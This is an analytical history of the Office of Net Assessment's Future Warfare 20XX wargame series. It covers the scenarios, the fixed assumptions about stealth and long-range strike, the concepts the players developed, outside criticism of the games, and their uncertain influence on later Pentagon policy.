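# The Future Warfare 20XX Wargames of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

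## How the series began and how a game was played

Future Warfare 20XX was a series of nine wargames about a war between the United States and a large Asian power in roughly 2025 to 2030. The Office of Net Assessment, a small research office inside the Pentagon, sponsored the series, which ran from November 1995 to December 2000. These were seminar wargames, in which opposing teams discuss a situation and submit plans over a few moves while organisers judge the results. The designers left the year as "20XX" to avoid arguments over when a given weapon would exist.

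Most of what outsiders can learn about the series comes from *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series* (Vickers and Martinage, 2001), which set out the scenarios, method and lessons a year after play ended. It is an insiders' account, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank that had helped to run the games. Michael Vickers had also written the paper from which the series grew.

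### The office and the argument about a military revolution

Net assessment is the long-range comparison of the military strengths and weaknesses of rival states. Andrew Marshall came to the Pentagon from the RAND Corporation and directed the Office of Net Assessment, part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, from 1973 until 2015. He bought much of his research from contractors, think tanks and universities. The office's document log lists hundreds of their titles, on subjects as varied as Chinese railways and the religious wars of the Puritans.

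In the 1990s the office gave much of its attention to the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), a change in how wars are fought, caused by new technology combined with new concepts and organisations. In 1991 Andrew Krepinevich, later the head of CSBA, had studied earlier revolutions of this kind. *The Strategic Meeting Engagement* (Blackwell, 2000) summarises his conclusion that armed forces gained a strategic advantage only if they passed through four overlapping stages: a technological breakthrough, new concepts for using it, experiments with those concepts, and a rebuilding of the force.

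Marshall thought that the United States was about where it had been in the 1920s. In November 1996 he told a conference in Virginia that officers of that decade had seen the aircraft mainly as a scout and the tank as a tool for trench warfare, and had missed what each would become. Brown and Furrow (1997) recorded the meeting for the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) in *Revolution in Military Affairs Conference*, which shows how little the participants agreed on. Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University sorted opinion into four types. One, which he named after Admiral Bill Owens, held that information technology had already begun a radical change and that the services should cut forces to pay for it. The "uncertain revolutionary" saw the change as one more in a continuing series of revolutions and wanted broad experiment, accepting that many ideas would fail.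 The "Gulf War veteran" believed that the revolution was well under way and that good recruits and training mattered more than machines. The "skeptic" saw only slow evolution and considered human nature the constant in war.

The 20XX games were designed on the assumption that one side of this dispute was right. They were set after the revolution had run its full course, and players had to work out how to fight in the world it had produced. Skeptics could attend, but the rules did not allow a game to support their view.

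### From a concept paper to nine games

Vickers wrote *A Concept for Theater War in 2020* for the office in November 1993. In 1994 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton helped expand it into a table-top game, and in November 1995 SAIC's Strategic Assessment Center helped turn the table-top version into the first full seminar game. CSBA joined as SAIC's subcontractor in late 1996, and the two ran the series together until it stopped in December 2000. Between the games they held six workshops: three to prepare for games on aerospace, maritime and "dimensional control" issues, one on organisation and command, one on robotics and biotechnology, and one on redesigning the force.

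The office was running other games of this type. Its log includes a June 1994 game at the Naval War College subtitled "Large Peer Competitor - 2020", so the name 20XX gave its opponent was in use before the first seminar game.

| Game | Subject | Date of game report | Where the report is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | First seminar game, November 1995; no theme in the title | Not known | Footnotes of the 2001 report |
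| II | Aerospace | May 1996 | Footnotes and office log |
| III | Maritime operations | February 1997 | Footnotes and office log |
| IV | Theatre strategy in "multidimensional" warfare | June 1998 | Footnotes |
| V | The battle of Vladivostok | December 1998 | Footnotes |
| VI | Dimensional control (winning control of the air, the sea, space and so on) | July 1999 | Footnotes and office log |
| VII | Deep inland operations | February 2000 | Office log |
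| VIII | East Asian littoral, or coastal waters | June 2000 | Footnotes |
| IX | Included forcing a way into the Sea of Japan and clearing a defended building | Not known | None traced |

The lessons-learned report is publicly available in the Hoover Institution's online wargaming archive. The volumes on single games are known from citations in that report and from entries in the log, but no public copies seem to be in circulation. When Vickers and Martinage write that players in "several" games did something, readers therefore cannot check the claim against the volumes that contain the evidence.

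### The scenarios

All the games shared the same political background. The large peer competitor, which the designers modelled on a rising China, is an autocracy with a strong economy and an expansionist foreign policy. It has already "absorbed" Taiwan, and it controls an Asian common market through inducements and trade threats. Its weakness is that it needs far more energy than it produces and is short of water.

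War breaks out in one of three places. In the first scenario, the competitor invades an independent Siberian Republic, formerly the Russian Far East, to seize its oil and gas. It claims to be protecting its own nationals in Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and other cities of the Amur valley. In the second, it enters Kazakhstan to root out Uighur fighters who have been crossing into Xinjiang and to secure a new pipeline and more water. In the third, it intervenes in an Indonesian civil war because it wants a friendly government there and access to the Natuna gas field.

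Vickers and Martinage acknowledge that the designers chose these wars more for the military problems they posed than for their political plausibility. The Siberian war posed the problem of stopping a fast invasion from just across a border, by an enemy whose missiles and sensors were mostly on its own soil. The war in Kazakhstan was fought far from any sea. The designers combined Siberia with Indonesia to create a naval campaign in two theatres, from the Bering Sea to the South Pacific. They also kept Japan and a unified Korea neutral, which denied American forces their most obvious bases, so in the Siberian games American aircraft flew from Alaska. The competitor usually had shorter supply lines and the chance to strike first.

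### A game from the briefing to the last move

Each player began by reading a full description of the "20XX regime", a fixed account of how war would work in 2025 to 2030, and detailed lists of the available forces. The organisers also provided candidate concepts for using those forces, a doctrine, and strategic guidance for that game's crisis. Players could build on the concepts or drop them, as long as their alternatives fitted the regime's basic tenets.

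The lists deliberately overlapped, so a team that wanted to hit a distant target could choose among several kinds of aircraft, ship, submarine and missile. The organisers watched which it picked. They called these "systems-choice" questions, and much of the 2001 report is based on them.

One or more Blue teams, playing the United States, then faced one or more Red teams. A team usually had eight to twelve members. Most were field-grade officers (majors, colonels and their naval equivalents) whose regular jobs in the services or on the Joint Staff concerned future warfare. Australia, Canada, Germany and Sweden also sent people to some games. A game lasted three or four days and had three or four moves, with each side responding to what the other had done.

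It is less clear how the organisers decided the result of a move. Vickers and Martinage describe no combat tables, computer models or rules for umpires in their section on method, and their chapters on the concepts that came out of play give no tally of which side won. Their evidence is what the players chose to use, what they complained of lacking, and which plans they thought would work.

The organisers carried good ideas from one game into later ones. In Game II, on aerospace, players proposed a "UAV tender", a large stealthy aircraft that would carry a dozen or more small armed drones to a distant theatre, then launch, recover and rearm them. They also proposed a submarine that could launch replacement satellites. The organisers added both to the American forces in later games. This allowed the series to develop a concept over several years, but it also meant that the later games were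 not fresh trials, since players found earlier players' favourite inventions among the standard equipment.

Vickers and Martinage contrast their approach with most other RMA games, which gave players existing forces plus a few new weapons and asked for revolutionary ideas. In their experience, players then "just plug these new capabilities into traditional units". Players seemed to be more inventive when placed in an unfamiliar world, perhaps because their usual habits no longer worked.

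### Three assumptions that never changed

The designers held three "key drivers" constant through all nine games.

The first was that nuclear weapons limit war. Both sides have secure nuclear forces, so neither dares try to overthrow the other's government, and each treats the other's homeland as at least a partial sanctuary. The same fear restrains the use of the most destructive cyber and biological attacks. In play, this meant that Red could operate aircraft and missiles from home, while Blue might have to fight those aircraft in the air because the rules of engagement protected their bases.

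The second assumption was that offence tends to beat defence. When accurate weapons are linked to good sensors, "if you can be seen, you can be killed." Missile defences have improved by 20XX, and lasers can destroy some missiles in seconds, but an attacker can counter them. He can fire more missiles than the defender has interceptors in that area, make cruise missiles stealthy and very fast, surround warheads with decoys, or coat a missile and spin it so that a laser cannot burn through one spot. The games therefore assumed that missile defence would be useful but would never change the overall character of a war.

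The third assumption was that stealth survives. "Stealth" here covered every means of staying undetected: low radar reflection, small size, decoys, jamming, dispersal and hiding under the sea. New sensors can find vehicles under trees and follow ships over wide areas, but concealment has kept pace. Vickers and Martinage point out that if it had not, forces could hardly move and war would shrink to an exchange of long-range missiles, so the assumption kept that kind of war out of the games.

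The designers also described eight other features of the regime, including long-range strike, space warfare, unmanned aircraft and robotic ground forces. They thought one or two of these, such as space warfare, could fail to appear without fundamentally changing the regime, but a change to any of the three drivers would create a substantially different kind of war.

Keeping the premises fixed let the organisers compare games and notice when different groups of officers made the same choice. If Game III had assumed that submarines stay hidden and Game VIII that they do not, nobody could have told whether a different result came from the scenario, the players or the changed assumption about submarines.

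A game of this design cannot test its own premises, however often it is played. Its findings are conditional: if forces that are detected are destroyed, and hiding still works, experienced officers prefer forces that hide. If sensors in the real 2020s had become good enough to defeat concealment, all nine games would have been wrong in the same way, and their agreement would have been worthless as a warning. Vickers himself had told the 1996 conference that two contests, hiders against finders and stand-off attack against active defence, would help to decide the shape of future war, but the 20XX regime fixed the balance in both before play began.

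### What the authors and the critics said

Vickers and Martinage were open about this. They wrote that the three drivers "may ultimately prove incorrect", though current trends made them look probable, and they warned against drawing more from the games than a wargame can support. They suggested that later games might vary one or more of the drivers. Their closing list of research topics is narrower, proposing to loosen only the limits on attacks against nuclear powers' homelands and leaving the drivers on offence and stealth unchanged. The list also includes simulation tools, closer study of tactical encounters, and a scenario with a war between China and Japan.

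Their best proposal was an "alternative-forces" method, in which organisers would run the same scenario once with the forces already planned and again with partly transformed ones, then compare the results. This would have given the 20XX games something close to a control group, which they lacked.

The outside criticism described here was of Pentagon wargaming in general and did not name 20XX. Robert Haffa and James Patton, who had played on both sides in the annual games of the Army, Navy and Air Force, complained in *Wargames* (2001) that Blue generally won and that organisers easily mistook conclusions drawn from assumptions for facts. In one Air Force game, meant to stress-test a plan for small fighter forces at primitive bases, the umpires credited anti-tank weapons with high kill rates, and the plan passed. RAND research earlier that year had suggested that a clever enemy in difficult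 terrain might cut those rates to a fraction. In a Navy game, the Blue commander avoided shallow water for fear of mines and submarines, so the Navy learned nothing about surviving there, even though no real ships were at risk. These examples are damaging, although neither man was neutral. Haffa worked for Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-2 stealth bomber, Patton ran a submarine consultancy, and their article argues that the services undervalue stealthy bombers and submarines.

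The criticism that the enemy was too easy does not fit 20XX well, since Red had modern weapons and nearby bases and often struck first. The criticism about inputs does fit, because assuming that stealth always works limits what a game can discover in the same way as a kill rate that an umpire sets beforehand.

An earlier article, *Gaming the "System of Systems"* (Haffa and Patton, 1998), looked at why games had once served the Navy so well. Between the world wars the Naval War College played more than 300 of them, many about a Pacific war against Japan. The adversary stayed the same for twenty years, and the fleet could try out ideas at sea and feed the results into the next year's games. 20XX also had a constant adversary, but no one in 1998 could test a 2025 fleet at sea. Haffa and Patton also thought that a game could show the value of stealth in general, but not whether a particular bomber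 or submarine was better than its rivals. By that standard, the 2001 report goes too far when it moves from players' preferences to advice on buying specific aircraft. In 20XX, even the general value of stealth was partly an assumption built into the games.

Brown and Furrow reported that some participants at the 1996 conference felt RMA analysts had neglected small wars and peacekeeping, and had imagined only high-technology, Western-style opponents. Cohen added that the group had never faced the question behind Vickers's talk, whether future wars might be inconclusive. The 20XX players eventually returned to this question and found that each side could deny the other its aims, so such a war might be very hard to end.

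Marshall responded to the limits of gaming by turning from games to experiments. Blackwell drew up proposals for Marshall's office in July 2000, based on its parallel games with the armed services. In one, a Blue force flying from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada would try to open an air corridor against a Red air-defence force at White Sands in New Mexico, and success would depend on how many ground combat vehicles got through. Such a trial can prove its designers wrong in a way that a seminar cannot, although using equipment from 2000 as a stand-in would still have revealed little about the sensors of 2025. Money was also short. According to Haffa and Patton, Congress had cut the new Joint Forces Command's requested experimentation budget from $500 million to $30 million.

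### The 2001 defence review, a second series and the fate of the office

On 30 September 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld issued a Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of strategy. Vickers and Martinage wrote that the challenges at the centre of 20XX were "essentially identical" to those in the review, only "in more virulent form". These challenges were defending the homeland, projecting power against an enemy who can keep forces out, protecting satellites and information systems, fighting with large numbers of unmanned systems, and coordinating widely scattered forces.

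The games may have shaped policy, but the resemblance between the two lists does not prove it. Vickers and Martinage finished their report in December 2001, after the review was published, and could have described their own work in its terms. The ideas were also common by then. Haffa and Patton observed early in 2001 that almost every major study of future conflict warned of enemies who would deny access to American forces, and they cited Defense Science Board reports from 1995 and 1999. The games could have influenced policy through Marshall, whom Rumsfeld had asked to lead a strategy review early in 2001. Showing that they did would require drafts or testimony tracing a passage in the published review back to the games.

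The office returned to the format a few years later. Its log records a July 2007 CSBA report on a "Successor Regime Workshop Series", whose title suggests that the organisers were revising the old picture of future war. Reports on Wargames II and III of "Series II" followed in September 2007. Wargame IV took place at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, on 11 to 13 December, and its entry is dated January 2008. The report on Wargame V came in April 2008 and a synthesis of the series in September. The office lists no report for a first game. Whether the second series kept the three old assumptions is the most important question for judging the first, but it remains open because the log gives only titles and dates.

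Marshall retired in January 2015 and died in 2019. In March 2025, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, reassigned its staff and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities.

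## Fighting an opponent that can keep forces out

The United States has usually fought overseas by flying aircraft to bases near the war, unloading troops at friendly ports and bringing carriers close to the coast. The opponent in the 20XX games could attack all three. Military planners call this "anti-access", the use of sensors, missiles, submarines and mines to keep an enemy's forces out of a region. The designers gave the opponent a mature system of this kind before play began, and the players worked out how to fight in spite of it.

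### The network and its reach

Satellites carrying radar, cameras and radio receivers would be the first to spot a fleet sailing towards the competitor's coast. Over-the-horizon radar and long-range drones could then follow the ships, while acoustic sensors laid by submarines or aircraft picked up their sound underwater. Once the competitor knew the fleet's position, it chose a weapon by distance. Its stealthy cruise missiles had a range of up to 4,000 kilometres and could be launched from land, sea or air. Its mobile electromagnetic guns, which fire guided shells using electric current instead of an explosive charge, had a range of several hundred kilometres. Armed drones, quiet submarines and a huge stock of mines covered the closer waters.

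In the world Vickers and Martinage describe, this network could find and sink most non-stealthy surface ships within a few thousand kilometres of the coast. It also gave the competitor power in peacetime, since no merchant ship could cross the coastal waters of East Asia without the competitor's tacit consent.

Airbases and ports were easier targets because they do not move. The competitor could hit airfields with waves of accurate ballistic and cruise missiles, some of them carrying microwave weapons to damage electronics. Large transport ships would be most exposed while unloading at a known pier. Aircraft in flight faced fighters, armed drones, airborne lasers and surface-to-air missiles. Some of the sensors directing these weapons were receivers that picked up ordinary television and radio signals bouncing off an aircraft. Vickers and Martinage thought such a receiver might detect a stealthy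 bomber but probably could not track it, and most of Blue's air plans depended on this limitation.

### The time flank

A force's signature is whatever sensors can detect of it, such as heat, sound, radar reflections or radio emissions. Firing, landing and taking on supplies all increase it. The "time flank" is the period from when the enemy's sensors detect such an activity until the enemy can no longer track and target the force.

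Suppose, to use invented figures, that the enemy needs four minutes to confirm a target and assign a weapon, and that the missile then flies for six. A unit that shows itself and hides again within ten minutes survives, even if the enemy saw it at once, but one that needs fifteen minutes to win a firefight may be destroyed even if it wins. Faster missiles shorten the safe period, and decoys lengthen it by giving the enemy more to check.

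In the games, the American fleet included submerged gunships that exposed their barrels when they fired, so they worked in squadrons, with one ship shooting while another dived and moved. On land, taking ground became much easier than keeping it, because troops holding a position are a fixed target.

### Flying from 3,000 miles away

Blue gave up on airbases inside the theatre. Its aircraft flew from about 3,000 miles (4,800 kilometres) away, a little beyond the range of the competitor's longest-range cruise missiles. Blue used Alaska for the war in Siberia and Australia for the one in Indonesia. Vickers and Martinage also suggested Guam, although it is only about 3,000 kilometres from the Chinese coast, well within those missiles' range.

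An aircraft cruising at 550 miles an hour would spend about eleven hours of each mission flying there and back. Players therefore valued aircraft that could stay over enemy territory for a long time to hunt for hidden mobile missile launchers. This favoured the B-2 stealth bomber, which could fly 5,000 to 7,000 miles without refuelling, or loiter 1,000 nautical miles from its base for more than six hours. Players seldom chose stealthy fighters because they could stay only briefly over the target and used tanker fuel that the bombers needed.

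In Game II players designed a two-stage refuelling system. Ordinary tankers would serve aircraft along the safer part of the route and top up a second group of smaller, stealthy tankers, which would fly on into defended airspace. Even so, aircraft operating from such a distance would find it very hard to answer calls for help from troops in contact with the enemy or to keep enemy aircraft out of the sky day after day.

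Both sides regarded ordinary tankers and transports as a weakness. Red teams planned several times to attack American ones as far away as Europe, and some Red players wished they had stealthy versions of their own. Blue used stealthy transports to drop small groups of soldiers in powered exoskeletons. It often left behind the heaviest ground unit available, a regiment built around ten-ton armoured vehicles, because players thought it was too easy to detect and too hard to supply, and they could get similar firepower from drones and offshore missiles.

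### Submarines as the main strike ships

The capital ship of the American fleet in the 20XX games was the SSGN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carried several hundred conventional guided missiles. Vickers and Martinage proposed a nearer-term equivalent, which the Navy could make by converting Ohio-class submarines it no longer needed for nuclear deterrence.

Each of these boats had 24 missile tubes. Two would become hatches for special operations troops, and the other 22 would each hold seven Tomahawk cruise missiles, for a total of 154. Attaching two mini-submarines to the hull would reduce the load to 140, and two shelters for divers and their equipment would reduce it to 126. A boat could fire all 154 missiles in six minutes. A destroyer of the time had 90 launch cells but typically kept only about 30 land-attack missiles in them, so one submarine could carry about as many of these missiles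 as five destroyers.

Vickers and Martinage wanted to convert up to eight boats. Two crews per boat would keep at least four of the eight on station, with a total of 616 missiles. The other ten boats would remain for nuclear deterrence and could carry 1,920 warheads, with eight on each missile.

The SSGN's weakness is that it runs out of missiles after six minutes of firing. Players in Game III proposed supply ships that would dock with it under water, and generally thought the engineering problems could be solved at a price. An SSGN also depends on satellites and drones to find its targets, and the enemy will be attacking those.

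Ideas for two other missile carriers moved between the games and the rest of the Pentagon. The first game, in 1995, included remote missile pods, which were air-dropped canisters that each held six missiles with a range of 500 kilometres. *Joint Operations Superiority in the 21st Century* (1998), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, included a similar "missiles in a box". It also described an uncrewed "submerged arsenal ship" that a submarine would tow into place. The 20XX organisers added this ship to the options officers chose from, calling it the "undersea strike module". It could wait on the seabed for up to a year before a coded signal activated it.

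In Game VI, players asked for small, stealthy surface ships to enforce a blockade, because a submarine can sink a merchant ship but cannot stop and search it. They also wanted insurance in case a breakthrough in detection exposed the submarines, even though the rules assumed that submarines would stay hidden.

### Deterrence, first strikes and armed allies

Vickers and Martinage argued that a visible fleet might stop deterring an opponent who believed he could sink it quickly, or who doubted that the United States would risk it. They proposed an "invisible presence" of submarines, strike modules, missile pods and stealthy drones near the likely battlefield. They modeled this on the ballistic-missile submarines of the Cold War, which stayed hidden and whose deterrent value few people questioned. The United States would demonstrate its weapons in peacetime without revealing where they were.

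The comparison seems weaker than Vickers and Martinage suggest. A nuclear submarine threatens damage that no government could accept, but a government might tolerate being hit by a few hundred conventional missiles if it gained a conquest. Vickers and Martinage did identify two other problems. Allies may want American forces to be visible and to share the danger, and submarines waiting in the competitor's home waters could be badly outnumbered if its fleet put to sea without warning.

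The same technology made striking first more attractive. An aggressor could insert malicious code into a neighbour's networks in peacetime, then hit the neighbour's airfields, ports, power grid and headquarters at the same time as its allies' satellites. The aggressor's troops would seize the important places before help arrived. Players also described "cascading" preemption, in which a hidden cyber attack disables the systems that monitor satellites, clearing the way for an attack in space. Another plan used a non-lethal biological attack on a neighbour to create a pretext for humanitarian intervention.

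One answer, the "porcupine strategy," was to arm threatened allies in advance with drones, ground sensors, anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles, quiet diesel submarines and advanced mines. These weapons might not stop a determined invader, but they would increase his losses and slow him down, which matters a great deal when the relief force has to travel 3,000 miles.

### Retaking a city

If the invader did seize a city, Blue had to remove him but could not land a large army. Players worked out three ways to do this, mainly in the Vladivostok game.

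The first was a siege from a distance. Drones and ground sensors would form a cordon, long-range missiles would strike military traffic that crossed it, and small robots would search for enemy units inside. Hardly any American troops would be at risk. But defenders could scatter, hide and live off the city's supplies, while civilians went short of food.

In "high-end force" operations, light infantry, armoured vehicles and stealthy helicopters would enter from several directions and destroy the garrison. This offered the best chance of a decisive result, but it required landing and supplying many troops, who would become easier to detect whenever they fought. Players thought it might be possible only late in a campaign, after Blue had worn down the enemy's missiles and sensors.

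They preferred a middle course, "leveraged force". Small American teams would organise local soldiers and partisans, give them information from the American network and call in strikes for them. The teams would force defenders out of hiding, and the locals would supply the numbers needed for tasks such as house-to-house fighting. Leveraged force suited the game's conditions because it made the most of the few soldiers who could be landed safely.

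The preferred method also needs a friendly population, and Vickers and Martinage accepted that forces might have to besiege a hostile city instead. Vladivostok was an awkward test of this because its residents included some of the competitor's own nationals. The method could still be slow, since training local fighters would also take time.

### Why such a war might not end

If the competitor has taken Siberia's oil and gas fields, Blue can keep the oil from flowing without recapturing them, by firing an occasional missile at a wellhead or pumping station. But the competitor can use the same tactic against Blue's side, hitting power stations, telephone exchanges and government buildings whenever the local authorities try to restore services.

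Each side can keep this up cheaply from its own territory, where the fear of nuclear war partly protects its launchers, and neither can force the other to stop. Vickers and Martinage therefore thought that denial might prove a stronger strategy than preemption, despite the new opportunities for striking first. They warned that frustrated governments might escalate by using more destructive weapons or spreading the war to new places. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that homelands are protected. Without that protection, the war might end sooner or become nuclear.

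### A different answer from the same office

Blackwell's July 2000 study for SAIC, based on the office's parallel games with the armed services, gives some idea of how much the 20XX findings depended on their setting. Its scenario was a war in 2025 against a powerful Iran that was invading both the Caspian oil region and the Saudi peninsula.

This Iran had cruise missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres. It also had counter-stealth defences that could shoot down a substantial share of incoming American aircraft and missiles, so Blue faced a battle of attrition in the air. The 20XX players had kept ground troops far away, but Blackwell's "Strategic Meeting Engagement" sent them straight from the United States into combat within 96 hours. Aircraft would open a corridor about 100 nautical miles wide and 800 deep, and protect a landing area some 200 kilometres across. Ground units would then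 attack from many directions at once, in fights lasting no more than half an hour.

Blackwell wanted ground forces because missiles may not be enough. There may be too many targets, terrain may shield them, or the target may not be a physical object. Ground forces could also threaten Tehran and make the invading armies turn back. The 20XX players had accepted part of this argument, since they too landed soldiers to hunt missile launchers, but they wanted very light troops. Blackwell's force relied on an armoured vehicle of 10 to 15 tons, much like the one that Blue teams in 20XX chose not to deploy.

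The plan required Blue to know where all its own forces were at all times, locate every one of tens of thousands of possible targets, and destroy 75 per cent of the weapons guarding Iran's airspace and approaches. Blackwell wrote that the operation could not be risked without the information advantage. The vehicles were also supposed to escape incoming missiles by moving one kilometre in 20 seconds. That requires a speed of 180 kilometres an hour, but the study gives their cross-country speed as 75 kilometres an hour.

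The study shows that officers and analysts working with many of the same imagined weapons could reach a different view of ground forces when the scenario and the concept changed. It does not show that the 20XX players were wrong to leave the armour behind. The study and the 20XX games agree on bombers, missile submarines and drones, but this is weak confirmation because both had the same contractor and sponsor.

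### What the Pentagon bought

| Advice in 2001 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Buy more B-2s and begin research on a successor for 2020 to 2025 | Production stayed at 21; the successor, the B-21, first flew in 2023 |
| Convert up to eight Ohio-class submarines | The Navy converted four |
| Build prototypes of a stealthy "Streetfighter" of about 2,000 tons | The idea fed into the larger Littoral Combat Ship, which critics thought too lightly armed |
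| Develop stealthy transports and refuelers | Neither entered service |
| Question the 80-ton Crusader howitzer | Rumsfeld cancelled it in 2002 |
| Consider buying fewer Comanche helicopters | The Army cancelled the programme in 2004 |

There is little evidence that the games drove these decisions. Vickers and Martinage reported that the next budget would probably pay for converting the first four submarines, so their distinctive request was to convert four more, which the Navy never did. The press had already reported doubts about the Crusader. The Pentagon followed the advice most fully when it called for cancelling a program.

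In *Improving Force Development Within the U.S. Department of Defense*, David Ochmanek (2018) of the RAND Corporation tried to explain why warnings about China had produced so little. He argued that intelligence agencies had tracked China's missiles well enough, but Rumsfeld wanted a general "transformation" and rejected planning against particular threats, which left no clear case for particular weapons. His successor, Robert Gates, put the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan first. From 2011, legal limits on spending meant that every new idea threatened the funding of an existing programme. The services modernised their submarines and aircraft, but had no ready answer to attacks on airbases, satellites and surface ships.

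### AirSea Battle and the present balance

CSBA continued to make the argument publicly in *AirSea Battle*, published in May 2010 and written by van Tol and Gunzinger with Andrew Krepinevich and Jim Thomas. The report examined how the United States and its allies could keep a stable military balance in the western Pacific as anti-access weapons made the usual American operations riskier and more costly (CSBA, 2010). The Washington Post's *U.S. model for a future war fans tensions with China* (2012) described a plan in which stealthy bombers and submarines, weapons familiar from the 20XX games, would begin the campaign by attacking China's long-range radars and missiles.

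Beyond CSBA's own part in the games, there is good evidence of a connection through the people involved. Jan van Tol was a military assistant to Andrew Marshall from 1993 to 1996 and again from 2001 to 2003, so he was there for both the first games and the delivery of the final report. The U.S. Naval Institute traces the 2010 work to CSBA analysts who had taken part in Net Assessment's anti-access games of the 1990s, although it does not single out 20XX.

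Other accounts trace the concept to different origins. The Washington Times (2011) dated it to worries that began in 2005 and gave much of the credit for changing military opinion to Michael Pillsbury, then working for Marshall. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Who Authorized Preparations for War with China?* stressed Pacific Vision, an Air Force game of October 2008 that Marshall's office partly funded. 20XX was probably one of several sources, all of which involved Marshall's small office.

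The games had largely spared both homelands, but AirSea Battle, which came later, contemplated conventional strikes on China. Small Wars Journal's *Air-Sea Battle and the Office of Net Assessment* (2012) reported that some Asia specialists feared such attacks could start a nuclear war, and that Army and Marine officers complained about the expense.

China's real forces now resemble the imagined network in several respects. The Pentagon says China's DF-26 ballistic missile has a range of up to about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam, and can attack ships. In the games, a stealthy cruise missile had that reach. But China has also built a large surface fleet with three aircraft carriers, the kind of visible ships that could not survive near a well-armed coast in the 20XX games.

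In a game reported in April 2026, the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, asked about 60 players to fight over Taiwan in 2035. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*, one American (Blue) team had the force that current plans would produce, while the other had fewer fighters but more stealthy bombers and drones. This was close to the "alternative-forces" method that Vickers and Martinage had recommended in 2001.

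Both teams faced the old problem of where to base their aircraft. Chinese missiles destroyed many aircraft on the ground at forward bases, and the organisers judged that these losses exceeded losses in air combat. Using more distant bases made the aircraft safer but reduced the number of missions they could fly. The teams split their forces between forward and distant bases and attacked in pulses, whereas the 20XX games had ruled out forward bases. The team with more bombers could strike deep inside China and might have stopped the invasion. The organisers thought the currently planned force would fail.

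This finding on stealthy bombers is hardly independent, because the association that organised the game wants money moved from the Army to the Air Force and Navy. It also publishes the magazine, and the project's spokesman, Mark Gunzinger, co-wrote *AirSea Battle*. A less convenient result for the association was that neither team could keep fighting through a long war, because both lost aircraft too quickly for the number they had.

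## Unmanned systems and robot-assisted soldiers

Blue teams had a strong reason to prefer unmanned aircraft because their missions involved long flights from distant bases, followed by long waits over enemy territory. Vickers and Martinage observed that a pilot's alertness begins to fade after a few hours on patrol, whereas a drone could stay up for days. They thought endurance over defended territory might become a key measure of a military aircraft.

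### Armed drones and their carrier

The unmanned combat air vehicle (UCAV), an armed drone, played a large part in every game. Players used UCAVs to bomb targets deep inland, fight enemy aircraft, support troops, hunt missile launchers, and attack ships and submarines. The designers had pushed players toward UCAVs, since in the 20XX regime drones overhead and missiles offshore had already replaced most short-range artillery.

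In 2001 Boeing was building a UCAV for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It was 26 feet long and would carry up to a dozen 250-pound bombs at 550 miles an hour. Its combat radius would be 1,000 miles at most, about a third of the distance from Blue's bases to the war, so Vickers and Martinage wanted it to refuel in the air as soon as practical.

Players in Game II proposed another solution to the problem of range, a flying drone carrier called the "UAV tender". Its UCAVs could be small and short-ranged but still fly several missions each, and some could protect the tender from enemy fighters. Recovering and rearming them in flight would be the hardest part. In a footnote, Vickers and Martinage suggested that the tender could instead carry expendable loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it.

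Blue teams also wanted surveillance drones that could watch one area for days, because a satellite soon passes out of view. The Air Force's new Global Hawk could fly 5,000 kilometres from its base and watch an area for up to 24 hours, but Vickers and Martinage expected better air defences to drive it out of contested airspace. They wanted to restart development based on "Quartz", a stealthy 1980s design with a wingspan of about 250 feet that could stay at 80,000 feet for several days. Two or more such drones could take turns sending radar pulses while all of them received the echoes, because a radar reveals its position when it transmits.

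### Infantry in powered suits

Vickers and Martinage counted the popularity of exoskeletons, which are powered robotic suits, among the main surprises of the series. In the games, an exoskeleton let a soldier march long distances under a heavy load without tiring, move in short bursts of speed, control robots and project false images of himself. The designers had intended it as special equipment for elite infantry fighting in cities.

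In the first game, players took the suited soldiers out of their larger units and used them to hunt the competitor's long-range weapons. In the Siberian version of this plan, stealthy transports flew the soldiers in over the pole. They split into small teams, travelled overland, and attacked missile launchers and electromagnetic guns simultaneously so that other forces could follow. The crews of these weapons could hit a ship hundreds of kilometres away but were poorly prepared for infantry at close range. Players used the same idea in several later games.

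They also planned to supply the teams by GPS-guided parachute. Commanders would monitor each team's activity, predict its needs, and drop a package at a point marked on the soldiers' digital maps. Vickers and Martinage do not explain how soldiers deep in Siberia would recharge their suits, although they thought energy storage might be the one essential technology still out of reach.

Players liked the exoskeleton because it made a very small force more powerful, not because they favoured robots for their own sake. Blue often left its armoured regiment behind, even though the regiment was largely robotic and only one in four of its combat vehicles had a crew.

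### Task forces of one

In Game I, the designers combined land, sea and air forces at the level of a regiment or a single large ship, while the real forces of 2001 did so at much higher levels, such as an Army corps. The players went further and created hundreds or thousands of "micro joint task forces", each of which might contain only one soldier.

If a satellite detected what might be a missile launcher, a soldier in an exoskeleton would move close enough to confirm it and mark its position, and a circling UCAV or a submarine offshore would fire at it. This task force would then dissolve, and the soldier would join another. His regiment would train and equip him but would not necessarily command him in battle. For bigger jobs, such as storming a building, as many as 64 suited soldiers might fight together as a company.

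Such a system would give junior people much more responsibility, and Vickers and Martinage noted that officers would need training with the other services from the start of their careers. It would also be fragile, because a soldier who lost contact with the network would lose most of his firepower and have few comrades nearby to help.

### Robots inside a building

Players in Game IX planned an assault on a heavily defended building. Crawling robots would enter through drains and ventilation shafts while bird-sized drones perched on the window ledges. Together they would map the rooms and roughly locate the soldiers and civilians. Other robots would help break through the walls. Fast "micro air vehicles" would then fly down the corridors ahead of the troops to look for enemies and booby traps, and armed ones would clear some floors so the troops did not have to.

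Larger ground robots carried heavy guns, ammunition and radars that could see through walls, or cleared mines. Vickers and Martinage recognised that an intelligent defender could disrupt the assault with powerful jammers while keeping his own network running over fibre-optic cable.

### Baits and killers

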